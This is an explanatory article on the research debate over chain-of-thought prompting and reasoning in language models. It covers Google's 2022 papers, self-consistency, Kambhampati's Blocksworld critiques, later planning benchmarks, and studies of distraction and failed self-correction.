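# The debate over chain-of-thought prompting and the reasoning research of Ed H. Chi and his colleagues

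## What the 2022 papers showed and how Chi and Zhou have described it

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out the steps of a solution before it gives the answer. Nine researchers at Google, among them Jason Wei, Ed H. Chi and Denny Zhou, introduced it in January 2022 and reported large gains on school mathematics problems for the biggest models of the time. Developers have since trained language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out right). Whether any of this amounts to reasoning is still in dispute. The leading critic, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, denies that the success of step-by-step examples shows that models reason.

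A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, or token, from the text before it. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. One common way to set the model a task is to put a few solved examples, called exemplars, in the prompt before the new question, so that the model continues the pattern. The exemplars affect the model's output only as text in the prompt and don't change its internal weights.

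### Worked steps in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) begin *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with an exemplar about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 more, and a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. When the exemplar's solution stated only that the answer was 11, the model wrongly answered 27 for the cafeteria. The researchers then changed only that solution, writing out its steps: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. This time the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The team calls these intermediate steps in ordinary language a "chain of thought".

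The idea of using written steps predates 2022. In *Teach Language Models to Reason*, a set of lecture slides from December 2023, Zhou (2023) credits three predecessors. Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions to word problems in 2017; Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a much larger collection in 2021; and Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to predict a program's intermediate results line by line. All three groups needed worked solutions to train on, which are expensive to collect. The Google team showed that a handful of examples in the prompt could bring out the same behaviour in a model not trained for it.

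For the main experiments, they wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight on four sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS. They used four different exemplars for a fifth set, AQuA, which consists of multiple-choice algebra questions. They tested models from five families. The largest was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The most striking results were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps to solve. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

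| Model | Parameters | Exemplars with answers only | Exemplars with chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

PaLM's 56.9% beat the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. Far stronger systems have long since replaced every model in the table, so the scores matter now only as the evidence for the original claim.

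Wei and colleagues concluded that the benefit appears only at around 100 billion parameters, although chain-of-thought prompting tripled the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Still, most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with chains of thought than without, and the team found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. They also warned that size is hard to separate from other things that grow with it, such as the amount of training computation.

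The gains depended on how many steps a problem needed. On MultiArith, a multi-step subset of MAWPS, PaLM 540B improved from 42.2% to 94.7%. On a subset of one-step problems it scored 94.1% either way, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it gained less than two points. This fits the idea that the written steps help by splitting a long calculation into short ones, and the team ran controls to rule out simpler explanations. LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. It solved 5.4% when the exemplars contained only an equation before the answer, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did not help either. So on these problems the gain seems to require steps written in words before the answer, so that the answer can depend on them.

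Wei and colleagues also read some of the output by hand. Of 50 GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA reached the right answer, 48 or 49 had sound steps (the main text and the appendix differ by one). Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% had only a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings or were incoherent. They qualified the first figure, noting that a free-response arithmetic problem is hard to get right by luck, whereas a model can easily reach the correct answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question through faulty reasoning.

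Who wrote the exemplars made little difference on the word problems. Three members of the team wrote their own versions, and all of them beat answer-only prompting by a wide margin. On other tasks it could matter enormously. In a preliminary trial, the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed to write a working chain of thought despite their best efforts, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. To their credit, the team reported this result. A critic could fairly use it against them, since a person who understood what reversing a list means would hardly need the third researcher's wording.

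The paper's title says that prompting "elicits reasoning", but Wei and colleagues are more guarded in the discussion section. They write that chains of thought imitate the thought processes of human reasoners, but that "this does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and they leave that question open. They add that the steps are not guaranteed to be correct and that a chain may lead to a right or a wrong answer.

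Much of the later argument depends on that sentence, because "reasoning" has two meanings in the paper. It can describe a kind of task that people solve in several steps, or what happens inside the system that solves it. The experiments provide good evidence about tasks but little about the inner process. The team acknowledged this in the discussion section, but the caveat was often lost when the work was described elsewhere. Google's May 2022 announcement, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022), makes the bolder claim in its title and omits the caveat from its text.

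### Taking a vote

Two months after the first paper, much the same group proposed an improvement in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). A model usually produces text by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step, which yields a single chain of thought. The group kept the worked exemplars but sampled tokens partly at random, so repeated runs on the same question gave different chains. They then discarded the chains and kept the most frequent final answer.

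The stock example, which Zhou (2025) was still using three years later in *LLM Reasoning*, is a word problem about Janet's ducks. They lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the problem asks how much she makes. One sampled response subtracts 3 and 4 from 16, gets 9 and answers $18. Another sets up the correct expression, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but miscalculates it as $26. A third does the subtractions one at a time and also answers $18, so $18 wins the vote. The method assumes that sound solutions reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

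With 40 samples for each question, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 points. The baseline differs slightly from the first paper's 56.9%. OpenAI's Codex model rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, while the much smaller UL2 gained only about three points. The method requires generating 40 times as many solutions, and it works only for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

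Zhou has objected to calling this mere majority voting. In probability terms, the chance of an answer is the sum of the chances of all the chains that end in it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain, answer | question), summed over all chains.

Greedy decoding follows one probable-looking chain and takes its final answer. The goal is to find the most probable answer, which requires adding up the probabilities of all the chains that lead to each answer. Nobody can list every chain, but sampling some and counting their answers gives an estimate. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole response, adjusted for length. The score barely changed, at 74.1%, because the model assigned its responses similar probabilities, including the wrong ones. The improvement came almost entirely from agreement among the samples rather than from these probabilities.

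### Who did what

Chi is the seventh of nine authors on the first paper and the fifth of eight on the second. The contact authors are Wei and Zhou for the first paper and Xuezhi Wang and Zhou for the second. Chi, now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, came to the subject from research on web users and recommendation systems. The biography in an older Google Research staff profile, *Ed H. Chi*, does not mention chain of thought. On his own site, Chi (2025) writes that he "initiated and oversaw LLM [large language model] reasoning, including co-inventing Chain-of-Thought". Zhou refers to "the reasoning team that I founded and lead" in the abstract of *LLM Reasoning*, a talk at the Wharton School.

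Both accounts can be true, since a senior manager may start and supervise a line of work while someone else builds and runs the team. Neither account establishes who first thought of putting worked steps into the prompt. It would be a mistake to read Zhou's lectures as statements of Chi's views. Zhou has explained the work in public often and at length, while Chi has seldom discussed it publicly, and then only briefly.

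### From teaching to decoding

At first, both men described their work as teaching. The abstract for Chi's July 2022 talk in Taipei, Academia Sinica's *Some Recent Advances in Google Brain* (2022), credits large language models with "basic reasoning" and lists a part called "Teaching Machines to Reason". That October, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department advertised a seminar in which Zhou would ask whether people can teach language models as they teach humans, from a few examples (UW ECE, 2022).

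Zhou answered with some confidence a year later, in the September 2023 slides of *Teach Language Models to Reason*. He announced "a simple way to solve reasoning", which was to teach models "like teaching kids", and wrote that one demonstration is enough, as it is for humans. But he also qualified this account. In the same slides he compared training a language model to training a parrot to mimic human languages, and described chain of thought as "discovered, not manually designed". By December he had added a slide stating that the method fails to generalize to harder problems.

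A larger change followed in February 2024. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested how a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) responds to a question without exemplars. Under greedy decoding, the model tends to answer immediately. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, continues greedily from each of the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one. Some of the ten continuations contain worked steps.

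One of their questions was whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The greedy response was "odd", which is wrong. A response that started from a less probable first token gave his birth year, 1964, and then answered "even". To choose among the ten responses, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each answer by averaging the gap in probability between its first and second choices for each token of the answer. The response "odd" scored 0.117, and the one that gave the birth year first scored 0.978. When they picked the highest-scoring response to each of 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the picked responses contained a chain of thought.

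On the full GSM8K benchmark, the method raised the PaLM-2 Large model's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. A version of the same model that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, partly on worked solutions, reached 67.8%. Sampling ten responses and taking a vote, still without exemplars, reached only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began with a direct answer. For everyday arithmetic and common knowledge, then, the exemplars had mostly been drawing out reasoning the model could already write. This leaves open how the model acquired that ability.

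Wang and Zhou also conceded that models seldom produced chains of thought unprompted on complex and highly synthetic tasks. On those tasks the exemplars did play a "teaching" role, and the models mostly copied their format. This matters for the dispute with Kambhampati because artificial puzzles can test whether a model has learned a general method from an example or only what such a method looks like.

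By the time he lectured at Stanford in April 2025, Zhou had largely stopped comparing prompting to classroom teaching. He wrote in his slides that pretrained models are "ready to reason" without further prompting or fine-tuning, contrary to common belief. On this account, an exemplar works by shifting the model's probabilities so that responses with steps rank highest. He now called prompting "weird", saying that nobody shows another person similar solved problems before asking them a question. Most of the rest of the lecture was about training models on their own successful solutions, using a program to check the answers.

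In the lecture, Zhou defined reasoning as only the intermediate tokens between input and output. He said in *Large Language Model Reasoning*, the transcript of the talk, that he "never joined those debates" over whether language models can reason, because without a definition he had no idea how to answer. He told students to remember that the models are probabilistic and "are not humans", and said he avoided phrases like incentivizing a model to think. He was not entirely consistent, since on another slide he praised the "human-like reasoning process" that emerges from token-by-token generation.

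The definition protects Zhou from one criticism and exposes him to another. If reasoning simply is the intermediate text, then models that write such text reason, and Kambhampati has nothing left to refute. But the definition then tells nobody whether the text describes how the model got its answer, or whether the steps will still work on a problem unlike the examples. (Zhou does have a theoretical argument for why intermediate tokens matter, which concerns what they allow a model to compute.)

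Chi has continued to use terms from psychology. The abstract of his September 2025 talk, Academia Sinica's *The Future of Personalized Universal Assistant* (2025), proposes combining "System 1 and System 2 cognitive abilities" in one assistant. The terms refer to fast, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate thought. In July 2026, Lee's *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* (2026) reported him as saying that AI's next milestone will be to evolve from System 1 pattern recognition toward deeper System 2 reasoning. This forecast does not address whether a written chain of thought is the reasoning or only accompanies it.

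Chi appears never to have replied directly to the critics in public. The closest reply on record is an answer he gave after a talk in Taiwan, when students asked him about artificial general intelligence. He advised them to concentrate on making a great product and let others worry about the definition, according to 魏's undated university news item, *Speech by Dr. Ed. H. (VP of Research at Google DeepMind)*.

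## The Blocksworld test: does a worked example teach a general method?

Kambhampati has been less willing to leave the definition of reasoning to others. He is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and works on automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal. "Reasoning" has a fairly strict meaning in that field. A planner has to work out how its actions interfere with one another, and anyone can check whether the resulting plan works.

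In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he argued that language models instead do what he calls approximate retrieval, in which they produce likely answers from memory and from patterns in their training text. He compared a model's success to a candidate's answer to the old interview question of why manhole covers are round. The answer may have revealed something about the first people who were asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions.

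Kambhampati makes his "Clever Hans" argument in the same column. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until a psychologist found that it was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answer. Kambhampati thinks something similar happens when a person who knows the solution keeps prompting a model until it answers correctly. In his view, the model only guesses, and the person steers it, perhaps without meaning to.

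In the 2022 experiments, Wei and colleagues wrote their exemplars in advance and used the same ones for every question in a test set. Nobody was reacting to the model's guesses, so the argument doesn't apply in that form. But a weaker version does, because whoever writes an exemplar has already worked out how to split that kind of problem into steps, and the model may only have to copy the layout and fill in new numbers. Researchers can test whether it has picked up a method or a template by giving it problems that the method solves but the template doesn't fit.

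### Five prompts for stacking blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, ran such a test on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. B has to be moved before A is placed on it, because the hand can't lift a covered block.

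Blocksworld suits the question because the rules are the same for twenty blocks as for three, and a short program can check any plan. A simple method that always works is to put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so n blocks take at most 2n moves. A person who understood the method from a three-block example could apply it to twenty blocks.

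Stechly and her colleagues wrote five prompts, from very general to very specific. The first told the model to think step by step. The second, which could be used for any problem in standard planning notation, explained what makes a plan valid and described the state of the world before and after each action. The third demonstrated the unstack-and-rebuild method, which works for all Blocksworld problems. The fourth covered only problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The fifth narrowed these to towers in alphabetical order.

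The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with the three most specific prompts, each tested on the kind of problem it was written for. The figures come from the June 2024 version of the paper.

| Method in the prompt | Problems | Baseline | With the worked method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack and rebuild | General Blocksworld | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Stacking | Table to one tower | 8.8% | 59.3% |
| Alphabetical stacking | Table to one alphabetical tower | 5.9% (1 of 17) | 94.1% (16 of 17) |

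The more closely the prompt matched the problem, the more it helped. The gains also shrank quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the prompt's examples. The team concluded that chain-of-thought prompting does not teach a model a general procedure. They attributed the improvement to people tailoring the prompt to a narrow class of problems, which takes a lot of work.

The first row of the table partly counts against them. The unstack-and-rebuild prompt, the one that states a general method, nearly quadrupled GPT-4's score. It should have helped much less if exemplars supplied only a template for narrow cases. But a system that had learned the method would not fail on seven problems in ten. The result fits something in between, such as a procedure that the model could follow for a few blocks before making mistakes.

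The alphabetical result is better evidence for the critics than the falling curves are, even though it rests on only 17 problems. GPT-4 built all but one of the towers. Only one alphabetical tower of each height is possible, so the problems presumably cover 17 heights, which would mean that the model could write a long plan. It had trouble when it had to look up an arbitrary order of blocks in the question and follow it, rather than recite the alphabet.

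### Longer inputs in the Google team's own tests

Wei and colleagues had also tested longer problems, using two artificial tasks. In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, each person either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. The exemplars had two words or two people, and the test questions had up to four. These are the percentages that PaLM 540B got right.

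| Task | Length | Answers only | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 2 (as in the exemplars) | 7.6 | 99.4 |
| Last letters | 3 | 0.2 | 94.8 |
| Last letters | 4 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Coin flip | 2 (as in the exemplars) | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Coin flip | 3 | 49.3 | 98.6 |
| Coin flip | 4 | 54.8 | 90.2 |

Answer-only prompting failed completely on the longer versions of both tasks, since its accuracy on coin flips was no better than guessing, which gets half of them right. Chains of thought helped a great deal, but accuracy on last letters still fell by more than a third when the name went from two words to four. The 2022 paper reported both the improvement and the drop. It claimed only that chains of thought help large models generalize to longer inputs, not that the models learn an algorithm that works at any length.

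So *Chain of Thoughtlessness* argues partly against a position that the 2022 paper did not take. It is a fairer reply to what Chi and Zhou had said about teaching machines to reason, although Zhou had conceded the weakness on harder problems five months before the critics' paper was published.

Stechly and her colleagues tested much longer versions of the same two tasks and added a third, in which the model simplifies long arithmetic expressions made of single digits. Every intermediate result was also a single digit, so difficult calculations could not explain a failure. They found the same kind of decline as in Blocksworld. Performance fell least on coin flip, perhaps because the model has to track only which side is up.

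### Slips or templates

A model that knows the method could still show such declines if it makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake in 2% of its actions. The chance that a plan of k actions contains no mistake is then 0.98^k. Building a tower of three blocks from the table takes four actions, so the model would succeed 92% of the time. A tower of twenty takes 38 actions, and it would succeed 46% of the time. People who can add also make more mistakes on longer sums when they work by hand. A falling curve alone is therefore weak evidence of template matching.

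Random slips at a constant rate cannot explain PaLM's errors on the last-letter task. In the Google team's own results, the model scored 99.4% on two words, which at a constant slip rate would imply about 99% on four, but it scored 63%. The drop came when the input was longer than the exemplars, which is where a model imitating their layout would be expected to fail. This does not prove that PaLM was imitating them, since slips could also become more common as a text gets longer.

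### Planning by reasoning models

All of these results come from models that had not been trained to reason at length. OpenAI released the first prominent model with such training, called a large reasoning model (LRM), in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested this model, o1-preview, on PlanBench, their group's set of planning problems, for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model.

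The group also used a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the problems but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but no ordinary language model had solved even 5% of the problems. GPT-4 solved 10% when the prompt included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. This is some of the best evidence for the retrieval account of those models, because a system working from the rules should have been able to use the translation. The o1-preview model solved 52.8% without a translation, and 37.3% when the names were random strings.

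Valmeekam and colleagues called this a "quantum improvement" and wrote that o1, unlike its predecessors, seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner". This was a concession, since the group had argued for two years that language models could not plan.

The team still found that accuracy fell as plans got longer. On 110 larger problems, with six to twenty blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop either. The small problems needed between 2 and 16 steps. Even if all of them had needed only 2 and all the large ones 40, the accuracy on the small problems would predict about 64% on the large ones. The team mentioned another possible cause, that the preview seemed to have a cap on how much it could write before answering.

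The model was also poor at recognizing impossible goals. The researchers altered 100 problems so that each of two blocks had to be on top of the other. The model identified 27 of these as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. It was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred problems. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the solvable small problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. Valmeekam et al. (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, extended the tests to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download.

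Those scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's small Gemini 3 Flash model, without any added planning software, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Progress has been uneven, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the planning system the paper proposes.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, three planning researchers outside Kambhampati's group, ran harder tests. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), they wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. They also made a disguised version of each task by replacing the names with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner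 that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Blocksworld (of 45) | Disguised Blocksworld | All domains (of 360) | All domains, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

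Some of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. For even a 50% chance of finishing a plan that long, a model must make errors in less than about 0.35% of its steps. These models are far more reliable than GPT-4 was, whatever method they use.

Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning text that the Gemini models produced for Blocksworld problems and found that the models often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch. Stechly and her colleagues had tried to teach GPT-4 this method with a worked example. Corrêa's prompts contained two solved examples, both from other domains, so the Gemini models must have learned the method in training.

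A defender of the retrieval account can argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered a famous method, since it often recognized Blocksworld behind the random names and also recognized three of the other domains. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks when the names were disguised. Applying a remembered method can also count as knowing it, as we generally say that a student who follows a textbook procedure for long division knows how to divide. The Blocksworld tasks were new, so even if the model remembered the method, it still had to apply it to an arrangement of blocks it had not seen.

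The models still had clear limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 tasks in Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, not only the shortest. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and conventional planners keep a decisive lead at it. The models also used vastly more computation than the planners.

### The argument over collapse

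The best-known attack on reasoning models, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers called "The Illusion of Thinking", came out between o1 and these results. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made steadily larger, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Past a certain size, the models had what the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*).

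The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward test of understanding because the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A model that averaged one mistake per thousand moves would solve the ten-disc puzzle without error only about 36% of the time, even though the rule for choosing each move never changes.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a peculiarity in the training of an older generation of models, since replaced, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue". He also said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments, which suggests that he was not describing a new run of them. Bubeck has an interest in the answer, too. Still, the planning scores support his claim, even for models older than GPT-5.5, and it would be a mistake to cite the Apple paper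 as a description of current systems.

Kambhampati accepts that the limit has moved. He calls it the "inference horizon", the furthest a model's training lets it follow a procedure, and thinks the Apple team found where it was in 2025. He believes newer models have extended it unevenly by learning from more examples and better training signals, but that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". He places what they do between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

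Kambhampati's horizon account is harder to test than his earlier position. In 2023 he predicted, in effect, that changing the names would defeat a language model, and for GPT-4 he was right. The horizon account allows a model to succeed at any given problem size, as long as it fails at some larger one. Every physical system fails eventually, so Kambhampati needs to specify where and how a model that had learned the algorithm would fail differently. A sudden drop in accuracy just past the lengths in the training data would support him, while a slow decline that depended only on the number of steps would count against him. Outsiders can't easily check this for commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data.

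### Small models with known training data

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch, so that they know everything it has seen. A different group at Arizona State University did this in a 2025 paper on whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage". The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the experiment in a critical blog post (*Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*). The group trained a model with about 600,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of the size of PaLM 540B, to transform strings of letters.

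In Goedecke's simplified example, one instruction is to move each letter forward by one, so that A B C D becomes B C D E. Given the instruction twice, the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer, C D E F. The researchers then tested combinations of instructions that the model had seen only separately in training. The model often carried out a similar, familiar combination instead. It also did worse on sequences slightly longer than those in training, and made many more mistakes when they added a meaningless symbol. A little further training fixed any one of these problems but not the others.

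The result is very clear evidence of template matching in this model. The paper also concludes that the apparent reasoning of language models may be a mirage, but Goedecke doubts that abilities which appear only in large models can be studied in a tiny one that lacks them. He also argues that the task requires no decisions. A reasoning model working on a hard problem can abandon a failing approach, write something like "wait" and try another, whereas the letter model can only carry out its instructions, which Goedecke calls computation rather than reasoning.

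Both points are good reasons not to extend the result to current systems. But the objection about computation also weakens the case for chain-of-thought reasoning. Joining last letters and tracking a coin are computation in exactly this sense, so if failure on such tasks isn't evidence about reasoning, neither is PaLM's success on them in 2022.

Goedecke also complains that the paper never compares models with people, who rely on familiar patterns and make mistakes outside their own field too. That is true, and it weakens any claim that only humans really reason. The missing comparison matters less to the narrower question of whether a model can apply a method reliably. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system "to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not they call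 it reasoning.

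## The Google team's own evidence of limits: irrelevant facts and self-correction

Some of the best evidence that models apply methods unreliably came from Google. Chi and Zhou were two of the eight researchers behind *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Zhou, but not Chi, also worked on a study that found that models usually made their answers worse when they tried to correct them.

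### One irrelevant sentence

In one problem Shi and her colleagues used, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. They inserted a sentence before the question stating that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. That fact is irrelevant to the question, so the answer is still 24.

The team took 100 GSM8K problems that had been solved with at least one of its prompts and used templates to add one such sentence at a time. They tested 4,000 of these variants. With one worked example in its prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones.

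One problem asked how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she buys an $8 bar that lasts two months. Codex correctly answered $48. The team then added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. Codex copied the whole story into its chain of thought, multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. It never used the irrelevant ten, but its calculation left out the fact that each bar lasts two months.

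Distraction may not explain the entire drop. Because the team kept only problems that one of its prompts had solved, some of the original successes were probably lucky, and almost any rewording would have lowered the score a little. But the content of the added sentence also mattered, since Codex scored 80.7% when it was off topic (about somebody's shoe size, for example) and 63.1% when it was on topic. A model that reliably identified the facts the question needed would have done equally well on both.

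Shi and colleagues also report that Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems whichever irrelevant sentence they added. This result makes Codex look worse than it is, because each problem had about 40 variants in the sample. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the prompt told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and to 76.8% when the exemplar itself contained an irrelevant sentence. Self-consistency with 20 samples raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 samples was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly all the altered problems, but not reliably.

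Adding exemplars did not always help. On ordinary GSM8K problems, a prompt with four exemplars scored 66.3% and a prompt with one scored 60.3%. On altered problems that took more than two steps, when both prompts included the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, the four-exemplar prompt scored 70.6% and the single-exemplar prompt 76.0%. The team attributed the lower score to overfitting, which is close to the critics' complaint that models copy templates.

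Psychologists have found that irrelevant details also lower the scores of some children and adults, so distraction alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant facts still affected models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

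### Answer, review, revise

The second study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024. The team tested the then-popular idea that a model could catch its own mistakes if asked to check its work.

The team prompted the model to answer a question, then to review its answer and write feedback, and then to answer again using the feedback. Two rounds of feedback and revision took five calls to the model instead of one. The team called the procedure intrinsic self-correction when the model had no outside information about whether its answers were right.

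They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, and GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on the first two benchmarks. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, they used the known correct answers, called oracle labels, to stop the revision as soon as the model was right.

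| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
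| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without labels, no model scored higher than it had with its first answers. Some of the drops are tiny. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions on each of the two larger benchmarks, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three questions. The losses for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, are far too large to be noise.

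GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake.

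Even in one of the successful corrections, GPT-3.5 seems to have misidentified its mistake. In the problem, Christina invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags for each, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first allowed for the absent guests twice and calculated a total of $18, then revised this to the correct $24. But its review listed the mistake as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the problem.

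### Why oracle labels flatter the method

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues traced several of them to oracle labels, and simple arithmetic explains the effect.

In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. When it reviews them all, it changes 8 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so it ends with 77. If the experimenter uses labels to stop the model from reviewing answers that are already right, it reviews only the 20 wrong ones, corrects the same 5 and ends with 85. The model's judgement is no better, but self-correction now appears to add five points instead of losing three.

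In general, if a model starts with accuracy a, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − as.

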